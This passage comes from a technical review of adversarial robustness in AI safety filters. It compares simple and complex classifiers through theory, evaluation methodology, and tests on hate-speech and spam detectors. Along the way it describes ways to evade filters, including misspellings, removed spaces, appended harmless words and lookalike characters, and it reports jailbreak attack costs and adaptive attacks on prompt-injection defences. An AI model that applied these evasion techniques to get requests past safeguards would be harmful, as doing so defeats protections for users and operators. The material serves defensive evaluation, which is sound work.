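Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests replacing it with one that is merely too hard for neural networks of a given size. The construction resembles content filtering in one respect. Certain words are easy clues that a request is harmful, but misspelling them can remove those clues. The filter then has to work out what the request would let somebody do. The theorem doesn't establish how much capacity that takes, which is an empirical question.

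### When the data force the trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which no classifier, however complex, can be both very accurate and robust. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95 percent of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is weak, with a normal distribution that has variance 1 and mean $+\eta$ for one label and $-\eta$ for the other. If $\eta$ is $3/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features, averaging the weak features gives the right label more than 99 percent of the time.

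An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can move the weak features from one bell curve to the other. If the true label is +1 and the strong feature matches it, the attack leaves the strong feature pointing to +1 and the weak ones pointing to −1. An unaltered input with label −1 looks exactly the same in the 5 percent of cases where its strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the unaltered input correctly must therefore mislabel the altered one. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent has at most 76 percent.

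The best robust classifier for this task is extremely simple. It uses only the strong feature and is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. But ordinary training doesn't find it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard SVM has over 99 percent clean accuracy and under 1 percent robust accuracy, while adversarial training leads the same kind of classifier to 95 percent on both. Rounding doesn't help here, because the attack changes the weak features to values they often take anyway.

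A linear classifier can also be the best robust one when it uses many features. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies two classes with opposite average inputs, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same bell-shaped spread, which a matrix $\Sigma$ describes. If straight-line length limits the attack, the most robust of all possible classifiers is linear, with weights

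$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\tau$ is a number that is zero when there is no attacker and rises with the attacker's budget. It has the same role in the formula as the strength of a Euclidean penalty, so on these data the right response to a stronger attacker is more regularisation rather than a richer kind of function. If all the features vary equally and independently, $\tau$ only rescales the weights, and robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. In less symmetrical cases, robustness reduces it somewhat, even with unlimited data.

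Kumano also examines how a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns such tasks from labelled examples in its prompt. With enough layers and adversarial training beforehand, it approaches the best possible robust accuracy on tasks it hasn't seen. With ordinary training it never does, however much data it has. So a model with enough capacity to represent the robust classifier may still fail because of how it was trained.

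### How far apart are real classes?

The argument of Tsipras and colleagues assumes an attacker can make an input look like a typical member of the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible for four common image datasets. For each dataset, they found the closest pair of training images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel.

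| Images | Usual limit on the attacker | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The house-number figure leaves out three duplicate or noisy images, and the team also left out a few of the larger photographs. In every collection, images from different classes are more than twice the attacker's budget apart, so an attacker can't move an image even halfway to the nearest one with another label.

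If every harmful input is at least $2r$ away from every harmless one, a classifier exists that is always right and withstands every change of size up to $r$. Yang and colleagues write its score as

$$f(x)=\frac{\text{dist}(x,\text{harmless})-\text{dist}(x,\text{harmful})}{2r}$$

where each distance runs to the nearest possible input of that class. On a harmful input the score is at least 1. A change of size $r$ alters each distance by at most $r$, so the score can fall by at most 1 and does not drop below zero. The classifier simply picks the nearer class. Its score is smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of $1/r$, but it may be far from simple, since it depends on knowing where all the inputs of each class lie.

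Trained networks fell well short of this. On the small photographs, ordinary training gave 93.8 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy. The most robust network had 84.5 percent clean accuracy and 48.6 percent robust accuracy. It did much better on its training images than on new ones, so the team added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. This raised robust accuracy to 52.3 percent without lowering clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent. However, their measurements cover finite collections of images and show only that a suitable classifier exists.

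*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a more recent and different argument for complex classifiers. It compares the most robust classifier with the most accurate one when training can choose any function. If the accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the two boundaries lie within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of each other. If it has corners, the distance can be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A sufficiently flexible classifier therefore has to give up little accuracy to be robust against small changes, provided that the classes overlap in a well-behaved way. However, the finite-sample version of the theorem requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features. For ten features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is already $10^{15}$ examples.

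A network flexible enough to be robust may also have to be impractically large. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that about $Nd$ parameters are enough to classify $N$ training examples with $d$ dimensions robustly, but robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$. If the data vary in only $k$ directions, the number can be exponential in $k$ instead. These are worst-case results, and real data may require far fewer parameters.

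### How much data does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a task on which the robust classifier is linear and the only difficulty is learning it from examples. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud in $d$ dimensions. In any single feature the noise is much larger than the difference between the classes, but the features together separate them well. One labelled example is enough to learn a linear rule with 99 percent clean accuracy. If an attacker can change each feature by $\varepsilon$, learning a robust rule takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to constants and a logarithm. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, 10,000 times as many features therefore require about 100 times as many examples.

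This lower bound holds for every learning method, including the most complex. A learner with only a few examples can estimate only roughly where each class is centred. The best estimate of the centre is small in every feature, so the attacker can shift an input by the full estimate. This shift removes everything the learner could have used to tell the classes apart, and about half of the attacked inputs get the wrong label. The estimate becomes too large for the attacker to cancel only when the learner has more data.

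The team also studied a version with features of +1 and −1, which is Nakkiran's first task except that the learner doesn't know in advance which value of each feature points to which label. Linear learners again need far more examples to become robust, but a learner that starts by rounding the inputs needs only one. Schmidt and colleagues then put a similar thresholding step at the front of a neural network. With it, the network needed far fewer handwritten digits to become robust, since those images are almost purely black and white. The same step made no significant difference on small colour photographs.

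Schmidt and colleagues point out that the network could have learned the thresholding step, so building it in only reduces the network's capacity. This complicates the usual reading of Nakkiran's first construction as a case for complex classifiers. Although the rounded rule isn't linear, rounding helps by discarding information that only an attacker would use.

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers measures its richness as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) proves that if a class of VC dimension $v$ contains a classifier that makes no errors under attack, a number of examples of order $v/\alpha$ is enough to reach a robust error of $\alpha$. Ordinary learning needs the same order of examples in the worst case. This is compatible with Schmidt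 and colleagues' result, because robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning on an easy task without needing more on the hardest ones. In their task, with $d$ features, one example is enough for ordinary learning and robust learning needs about $\sqrt d$. Both numbers are below the worst-case guarantee for linear rules, which is about $d$ examples because their VC dimension is about $d$.

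The learner in this theorem produces a classifier more complex than those in the class it starts from. It repeatedly picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on a random half of the training examples, then combines the chosen classifiers by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite an earlier proof that going outside the class is sometimes necessary. In that proof, a class with a VC dimension of only 1 contains a robust classifier, but no method that must output a member of the class can reliably learn one. The theorem guarantees only results close to those of the best robust classifier in the starting class, and on Nakkiran's first task even the most robust linear rule performs poorly.

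### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

The best-known argument that robust models must be large concerns training data with some wrong or arbitrary labels. A model that fits such data closely has to give different answers to some inputs for no systematic reason. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large it must be to do so without steep changes in its output. Suppose there are $n$ examples with $d$ features and the model has $p$ parameters. If it fits the training labels better than their noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

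$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithms and a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, a model with 10,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of around 10 or more, and the bound falls to around 1 only at a million parameters.

The proof estimates how likely a smooth function is to fit random labels by chance. Many high-dimensional distributions have a property called isoperimetry, which makes any smooth function almost constant over nearly all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches $n$ labels that vary at random with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit, $p$ has to be about $nd/L^2$ or more, which rearranges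 to the formula above. A model of about this size is also large enough, since it can store all $n$ examples, using about $nd$ numbers, and place a smooth bump around each.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an earlier experiment on 60,000 handwritten digits, in which robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. The law suggests between 1 and 10 million parameters if the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 directions. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiment measured robust accuracy on new images while the law concerns the fit to training data.

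The law constrains small models much less if they don't fit every label. People who label text for safety often disagree, so a filter's training data contain this kind of noise. If a small filter memorises every label, its output has to change sharply between some nearby inputs. The law no longer applies if developers stop training early or regularise the filter enough that it doesn't fit the doubtful labels, and Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a way to avoid the bound. Training a large model and then compressing it doesn't avoid the bound, because the resulting small model faces almost the same one.

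Later work has extended the law, but having many parameters is still only a necessary condition for a smooth fit to noisy labels, not a sufficient one. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves the original conjecture behind the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for a broad family of two-layer networks. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that a weaker condition than isoperimetry gives the same bound if the number of parameters isn't too large relative to the number of examples. Peter also cites a theoretical study in which networks with a random, fixed first layer stay sensitive to small input changes however large the networks are.

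A smooth fit to the training data also does not ensure robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are related, and More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove a first connection in *Does Order Matter*. If a sufficiently smooth model fits its training labels better than the noise allows, its robust error must be higher on new data than on the training data.

### Capacity and in-context learning

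Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a direct claim for large models. They analyse a simplified transformer with a single layer that learns a numerical prediction task from $N$ examples in its prompt. The attacker changes the distribution from which the tasks come, by a distance of at most $\rho$. According to their bound, the attack adds at most

$$C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}$$

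to the model's expected error, apart from small terms. Here $d$ is the number of features, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $m$ is the width of each attention head, the component that compares parts of the input with one another. For a fixed tolerable error, the first term allows $\rho$ to grow in proportion to $\sqrt m$, so a model with heads four times as wide tolerates a shift twice as large. In simulations with widths from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew as $m$ to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5.

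The proof supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. The second term doesn't contain $m$, so wider heads stop improving the guarantee once that term dominates. More importantly, the paper shows that the trained model behaves like ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, and the formula for ridge regression doesn't contain $m$ either. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from an assumption about how sensitivity falls as heads get wider. In the same analysis, stronger regularisation makes the model less sensitive, which is an argument for simplicity.

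Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models on sorting requests into safe and unsafe after flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. Within one family, the number of flipped labels a model tolerated rose with size from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but was slightly lower at 7 billion. The exact figures deserve little weight, because some of the reported limits are around 60 percent, while the test as described flips at most half of the labels. Flipping labels also corrupts the examples that the classifier learns from, which someone disguising a request usually can't do to a deployed filter.

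### What carries over to text

Most of these theorems represent an input as a list of numbers and measure an alteration by how far it moves those numbers. People who disguise a request instead replace whole characters or words, and they are limited by the need to keep the result understandable to the guarded model.

This difference removes Nakkiran's first separation between simple and complex rules. Suppose the 40,000 numbers record the presence or absence of features in a text, so that an attacker can only switch a number between +1 and −1. Rounding then changes nothing, and the rounded rule always gives the same answer as the plain sum. Each switch moves the total by 2, so 100 switches lower the average total from 800 to 600, and the linear rule is still right 99.9 percent of the time. The attacker needs 400 switches to defeat it on about half of the inputs. Real filters are easier to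 fool because a short request contains few telling words, but that weakness comes from dependence on those words, not from thousands of tiny changes adding up.

The second construction applies much better to safety classifiers. It requires only that an attacker can remove an easy clue while leaving enough evidence for a more capable classifier to work out the answer. Misspellings, paraphrases and translations all do roughly that. If a filter can't recover the meaning with a simple cleaning step, it needs enough capacity to recover it another way.

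Yang and colleagues' result is harder to apply to text, because texts with opposite labels can be nearly identical. *How do I make a bomb?* and *How do I make a bombe?* differ by one letter, but a bombe is a frozen dessert. A filter that never changed its answer when one letter changed would have to treat both questions the same way. Closeness in meaning would be a better measure than the number of edits, but nobody can compute it exactly, and a good approximation is itself a complex model. Yang and colleagues warn that even for images, limits on pixel changes cover only a small part of possible attacks.

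Sometimes a disguised text is identical to an innocent one, as in the "food flavorings" case. If a filter receives only the answer, any function that classifies the innocent text correctly will misclassify the disguised one, as Tsipras and colleagues describe. Adding capacity can't help the filter distinguish them, but giving it the prompt as well can help.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem applies directly to text, since it allows any set of alterations, including misspellings and synonyms. But the learner must know that set in advance, and developers of safety filters usually discover a new way to disguise text only after someone has used it.

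Peter notes that the argument for the law of robustness needs only some measure of distance under which smooth functions are almost constant on most inputs. An edit distance between texts could serve, but none of these papers tests whether real text has this property. The model size that the law requires depends heavily on whether it does. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, which weakens the bound for a model with $p$ parameters from order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ to order $\sqrt{n/p}$. Under the weaker bound, a filter with about as many parameters as training examples could be smooth.

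## How can a simple and a complex classifier be compared fairly?

Developers can't determine from theory which kind of classifier is more robust on real text, so they have to test both. Many such tests accidentally favour one kind.

### Errors from before the attack

Attack success rate leaves out every input that a classifier got wrong before the attack, which makes a weak classifier look better than it is. Suppose a keyword filter labels 80 percent of unaltered inputs correctly, and an attack succeeds on 25 percent of those. A guard model labels 95 percent correctly, and the attack succeeds on 35 percent of those. The keyword filter has the lower attack success rate, but its robust accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent, while the guard model's is 0.95 × 0.65, or about 62 percent. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting clean and robust accuracy on the same inputs. With 500 test inputs,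 each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so a two-point gap may still be due to chance.

A fair comparison also depends on how the test combines several attacks. If misspellings fool a filter on 20 of 100 inputs and paraphrases fool it on a different 20, each attack succeeds 20 percent of the time, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds 40 percent of the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore advises counting an input as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Otherwise a test may show only that each filter is better against a different attack, which doesn't settle which filter is stronger. Separate results for each attack still help developers see what a filter misses.

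### Matching the false positive rate

A filter can catch more disguised requests simply because its threshold is lower. In this invented example, a word-count filter and a guard model classify the same disguised requests.

| Threshold | Word-count filter catches | Guard model catches |
|---|---|---|
| Each filter's default | 60% (flags 1% of harmless inputs) | 75% (flags 8% of harmless inputs) |
| Both flag 1% of harmless inputs | 60% | 45% |
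| Both flag 8% of harmless inputs | 70% | 75% |

At the default thresholds the guard model seems clearly better. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless inputs, the word-count filter is better. Testers therefore have to compare the two at the same false positive rate, and it has to be a rate the operator would accept.

Which of two classifiers does better can depend on the false positive rate at which they are compared. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe with MTK, a more elaborate detector that tracks how a prompt's activations compare with those of 1,600 reference prompts from layer to layer. The probe was trained on the same 1,600 prompts. On the model Llama-3, with thresholds set for a 5 percent false positive rate, MTK caught an average of 74 percent of prompts across twelve families of jailbreaks and the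 probe caught 68 percent. At a 1 percent false positive rate, MTK caught 17 percent and the probe caught 42 percent. The probe also did better at this lower rate on two of the other three models. The test used published jailbreaks that had not been adapted to either detector.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that language models generally classified texts more accurately when they reasoned before answering. But at a 1 percent false positive rate, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8 percent of harmful texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0 percent without it. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the classification was wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 percent as the reasoning went on. A higher threshold can't remove false alarms like that without also losing many correct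 detections. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same problem in a guard model for images and text, with 99.8 percent of its scores at 0 or 1.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful input a higher score than a random harmless one. But the AUROC includes performance at false positive rates that no operator would accept. Against one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94. It caught 11 percent of the jailbreaks when it flagged 5.4 percent of harmless prompts, and all of the jailbreaks when it flagged 7.6 percent. So even a small mismatch in false positive rates can determine which classifier looks better.

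The harmless inputs should also resemble real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5 percent false positive rate on a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged 12 to 27 percent of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model, and the linear probe flagged 12 to 20 percent. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, used a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On 192 new replies from each, with different request templates and source formats, the threshold flagged 8 percent of one model's replies and 36 percent of the other's. If the new replies had been of the same kind as the old ones, such a threshold would have flagged about 0.5 percent on average. Testers should therefore remeasure each filter's false positive rate on fresh traffic instead of relying on the target rate.

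### Harmless inputs that look odd

Disguised requests tend to look unusual, so a filter that flags anything unusual will catch many of them. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one that flags text a language model rates as improbable. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught every prompt from a family of jailbreaks that append a strange suffix, with three of the four models. The linear probe caught none of them. A test with only that family would have made the simplest filter look far better than the probe, but across all twelve families the filter caught only 9 to 17 percent.

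To detect over-flagging, testers should alter harmless inputs in the same way as harmful ones. A test that includes a misspelled request about breaking into a neighbour's house should also include *What colour should I p4int my front d00r?* and count a flag on it as an error. Bassani and Sanchez found Granite Guardian's over-flagging this way. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that a system allowed to refuse to classify adversarial inputs must, in some settings, still classify merely noisy ones correctly. People can also alter harmless content to trigger a filter, as *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) demonstrated with images.

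### Gradient masking

Many automated attacks follow the input gradient, but some classifiers have no useful gradient. A decision tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, and of a neural network behind a hard preprocessing step such as rounding. A gradient attack makes no progress against these classifiers, even if a tiny change would fool them. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a tree seem more robust than a neural network only because the attack was unsuited to trees.

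In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used hard steps, some changed the input randomly, and some ran computations so long that the gradient became uselessly small or large. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's developers had stated.

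One of these defences replaced the brightness of each pixel with yes-or-no values recording which of several levels it exceeded. Under its developers' own attack, the classifier labelled 50 percent of small photographs correctly. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using gradients estimated from a smooth approximation of the steps, and accuracy fell to 0 percent. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, accuracy was 80 percent under the developers' attack but 30 percent under the stronger one. Adversarial training alone gives about 50 percent, so adding the encoding made the classifier less robust, probably because it had been trained against the weaker attack.

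The developers' results already contained a warning sign. Images altered to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67 percent, whereas the attack that used full knowledge of the defended classifier reduced it only to 80 percent. An attacker who knows more can always do at least as well, so the second attack must have been flawed. Both papers recommend checks of this kind. Testers should suspect gradient masking or a faulty attack if:

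- an attack that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single step
- an attack without access to the classifier's internals does better than one with access
- random changes fool the classifier on inputs where the calculated attack failed
- allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, or allowing unlimited changes doesn't bring it to 100 percent.

A classifier without useful gradients can still be robust, as Nakkiran proves for the rounded rule in the paper's first task. But a failed gradient attack doesn't show that a random forest is robust, because other attacks may fool it easily.

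Comparisons between linear classifiers and deep networks can be biased in the network's favor. If testers calculate the worst change to an input for the linear classifier but have to search for it for the network, the linear classifier's robust accuracy is exact, while the network's is only an upper limit. The network may therefore look more robust than it is.

Gradients are an unreliable guide for attacking any text classifier, because words can't be changed by small amounts. Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only the final label. The label-only attack is especially useful for comparing a keyword list with a guard model. A keyword list returns only yes or no, so an attack that uses the guard model's probabilities has an advantage it wouldn't have against the list.

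### Equal budgets for the attacker

Suppose a random alteration fools a simple filter once in 1,000 tries and a complex one once in 2,000. The table shows how often an attacker gets a given request through.

| Tries per request | Simple filter | Complex filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The complex filter is twice as hard to fool on each try, but this advantage almost disappears at 10,000 tries. A test that allowed 1,000 tries against one filter and 10,000 against the other would mostly measure the difference in tries.

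Comparing the filters at equal computation gives a different result. If each try against the complex filter takes 100 times as much computation, an attacker with enough for 1,000 tries against the simple filter gets only 10 against the complex one, and succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. This is the right comparison when an attacker downloads a guard model and searches for weaknesses on their own computer. Howe and colleagues took computation into account when they compared models of different sizes. The number of queries is usually a better measure for attacks on a hosted service, because the company pays to run the filter.

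Athalye and colleagues object to any artificial limit on the attacker's computation. They argue that a defence is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That standard is sensible for a claim that no attack exists, but the operator of a safety filter can close accounts that trigger repeated flags, so forcing attackers to make more tries has some value. Reporting success rates at several attack budgets shows both whether the attacks tested succeed and how much effort they take. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack. If the success rate rises, the attack hadn't finished, and the earlier figure overstated the filter's robustness.

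Another way to compare systems is by the cost of an attack. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' models with the same 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They estimated how much an attacker would need to spend on random search to find a combination that worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way would probably cost over $14,000. These figures describe whole systems, including the main model's own refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of a filter.

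The size of the gap between the models depended on the attacker's skill. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 worked on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 3.5. Of 500 combinations an expert chose, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 1.7.

Errors in grading can also distort a comparison. Timm and colleagues used an automated grader to decide whether an answer was harmful, and checked it against human labels. The grader missed 24 percent of successful jailbreaks. This miss rate was similar for the two models easiest to jailbreak, which makes the ranking more trustworthy. But the grader missed 33 percent of them in biology and 11 percent in cybersecurity, so biology safeguards would look better than they were.

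### Static and adaptive tests

The FAR.AI test was static, meaning the attacks didn't change in response to the system being tested. A static test measures how well a filter handles existing attacks. A guard model may have trained on those attacks, and a keyword list may contain their most recognisable phrases. If testers design the attacks against one filter and then try them on another, the second filter has an unfair advantage.

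In an adaptive test, the developers finish the filter first, and attackers who know how it works then try to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models this way. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) also found that a guard that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed about one time in three once the attacker adapted.

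Adaptive testing can also change the ranking. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied defences against instructions hidden in the material a model reads. On one model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7 percent in static tests to 41.8 percent in adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best in static tests had attack success rates of up to 50 percent in adaptive tests. The static figures cover 420 cases, but the adaptive figures cover only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, so the choice of cases may explain part of the rise.

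*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used a better-controlled design, running the attacks with and without a guard while keeping the procedure, types of attack, number of samples and three rounds of refinement the same. The guard reduced attack success from 43.3 to 8.3 percent for attacks on privacy, but only from 53.3 to 43.3 percent in the hardest category. The same design would work for comparing two filters, with the attacker starting afresh against each.

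### What a report should state

Recent guidance covers safeguards in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, to involve third parties, and to repeat the assessment as new jailbreaks appear. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends shared benchmarks, false positive rates on harmless prompts, and separate results for each major way a company offers a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tracks how many harmful requests testers fulfil in the time they spend, which works for any kind of filter.

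For a comparison between a simple and a complex filter to count as evidence, the report should state:

- what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and how testers checked that altered requests kept their meaning
- clean and robust accuracy for both filters on the same inputs, counting the worst alteration of each input
- the false positive rate of each filter on realistic traffic, and on harmless inputs altered in the same way as the harmful ones
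- the number of queries and the amount of computation spent on each filter, with results at more than one budget
- whether the attacks were adapted to each filter, and what the testers did to rule out gradient masking
- whether either filter had trained on the attacks in the test.

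## What happened when simple and complex filters faced the same altered inputs?

The most direct evidence comes from tests that gave several filters the same altered inputs. On text, the results depended more on how a filter processed words than on its size, although none of these tests meets every condition for a fair comparison.

### Seven hate-speech detectors

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from four earlier papers and tried to get hateful texts past them. Two of the detectors, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used sequences of one to five characters as input. The other five, which used whole words, were another logistic regression, an LSTM (a network that processes a text in order and keeps a running memory), and three copies of a convolutional-recurrent network, which detects short patterns of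 words before processing them in order. Each copy was trained on a different collection of tweets.

Four of the designs, trained on the same Wikipedia comments, performed almost equally well on unaltered text. Their F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, were 0.87 for the convolutional-recurrent network, 0.86 for both character-based logistic regression and the small character-based network, and 0.85 for the LSTM. The training data mattered much more than the design, since no detector worked well on texts from a collection it wasn't trained on.

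The team then altered the hateful texts in six ways. They swapped two letters inside a word, replaced letters with digits, split words with a space, removed all spaces, appended 10 to 50 common English words, or appended 10 to 50 words typical of harmless training texts. The table shows the F1 score on the hateful class alone for five of these alterations.

| Detector and training texts | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Words split | Spaces removed | Common words appended |
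|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Small network, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression, words (offensive tweets) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| LSTM, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional-recurrent, words (offensive tweets) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
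| Convolutional-recurrent, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Convolutional-recurrent, words (tweets on refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Word-based detectors have a fixed vocabulary and treat every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. A text without spaces becomes one unknown word, so each detector gives all such texts the same score, and all five detectors scored them as harmless. A character-based detector still finds most of the character sequences it learned and loses only those that contain a space.

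A detector's capacity made little difference here, and the features it used mattered more. The character-based network did no better than character-based logistic regression, and the large word-based networks failed on text without spaces just as word-based logistic regression did.

The test separates character-based from word-based detectors less cleanly than the table suggests, because the two kinds were trained on different data. Both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments, which are about four times as long as the tweets used for the word-based detectors. The choice of data clearly affected robustness. With common words appended, the convolutional-recurrent network scored 0.64 after training on one collection of tweets and 0.18 after training on another. Architecture also mattered. On the same racist and sexist tweets, the LSTM did better than the convolutional-recurrent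 network with swapped letters but much worse with appended words. Training data can hardly explain the results for removed spaces, however, because a detector with a fixed vocabulary would treat the text as one unknown word whatever it had been trained on.

Appended words hurt both simple and complex detectors. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that a classifier combines evidence from the whole text, so enough harmless words can outweigh the hateful ones in a text that is still hateful. Keyword lists and monotone classifiers, whose scores no added word can lower, don't have this weakness. The word-based logistic regression was barely affected, but only because most of the non-hateful examples in its training data were offensive tweets, and adding common English words doesn't make a text resemble them.

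### What retraining and cleaning restored

The team also retrained each detector on a set that included an altered copy of every training text, a simple form of adversarial training. The F1 score of character-based logistic regression rose from 0.54 to 0.75 on text without spaces, from 0.61 to 0.74 on text with digits, and from 0.48 to 0.68 on text with common words appended. Most word-based detectors also recovered well from digits, because the team always replaced a given letter with the same digit and the new spellings became part of their vocabulary. But no word-based detector recovered from removed spaces, because each text without spaces becomes a single word that the detector did not see in training.

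A simpler remedy for character-based detectors is to delete all spaces before both training and use. An attacker then gains nothing by adding or removing spaces, much as rounding cancels the attack in Nakkiran's first task. Logistic regression scored 0.74 this way and the small network 0.72, so the loss on ordinary text was at most 3 points. Word-based detectors can't use this remedy because they need spaces to find the words.

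A spell-checker reversed much of the drop in scores caused by swapped letters. It raised the convolutional-recurrent network's score from 0.27 to 0.68 on racist and sexist tweets, but only from 0.23 to 0.43 on tweets about refugees and Muslims.

### Word counts and pretrained encoders

Gröndahl and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained language model, which did slightly worse than the other detectors in preliminary tests on unaltered tweets. Newer encoders such as BERT split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from their vocabulary, so they can still extract some information from a misspelled word.

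In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues trained seven spam filters on the same collection of text messages and altered spam in nine ways. Three of the filters counted words. fastText, a linear classifier, averaged the learned lists of numbers for the words in a message. The table shows the share of spam each filter caught and its false positive rate on ordinary messages.

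| Filter | False positive rate | Unaltered | Words split | Similar-looking symbols | Invisible characters | Letters from other alphabets |
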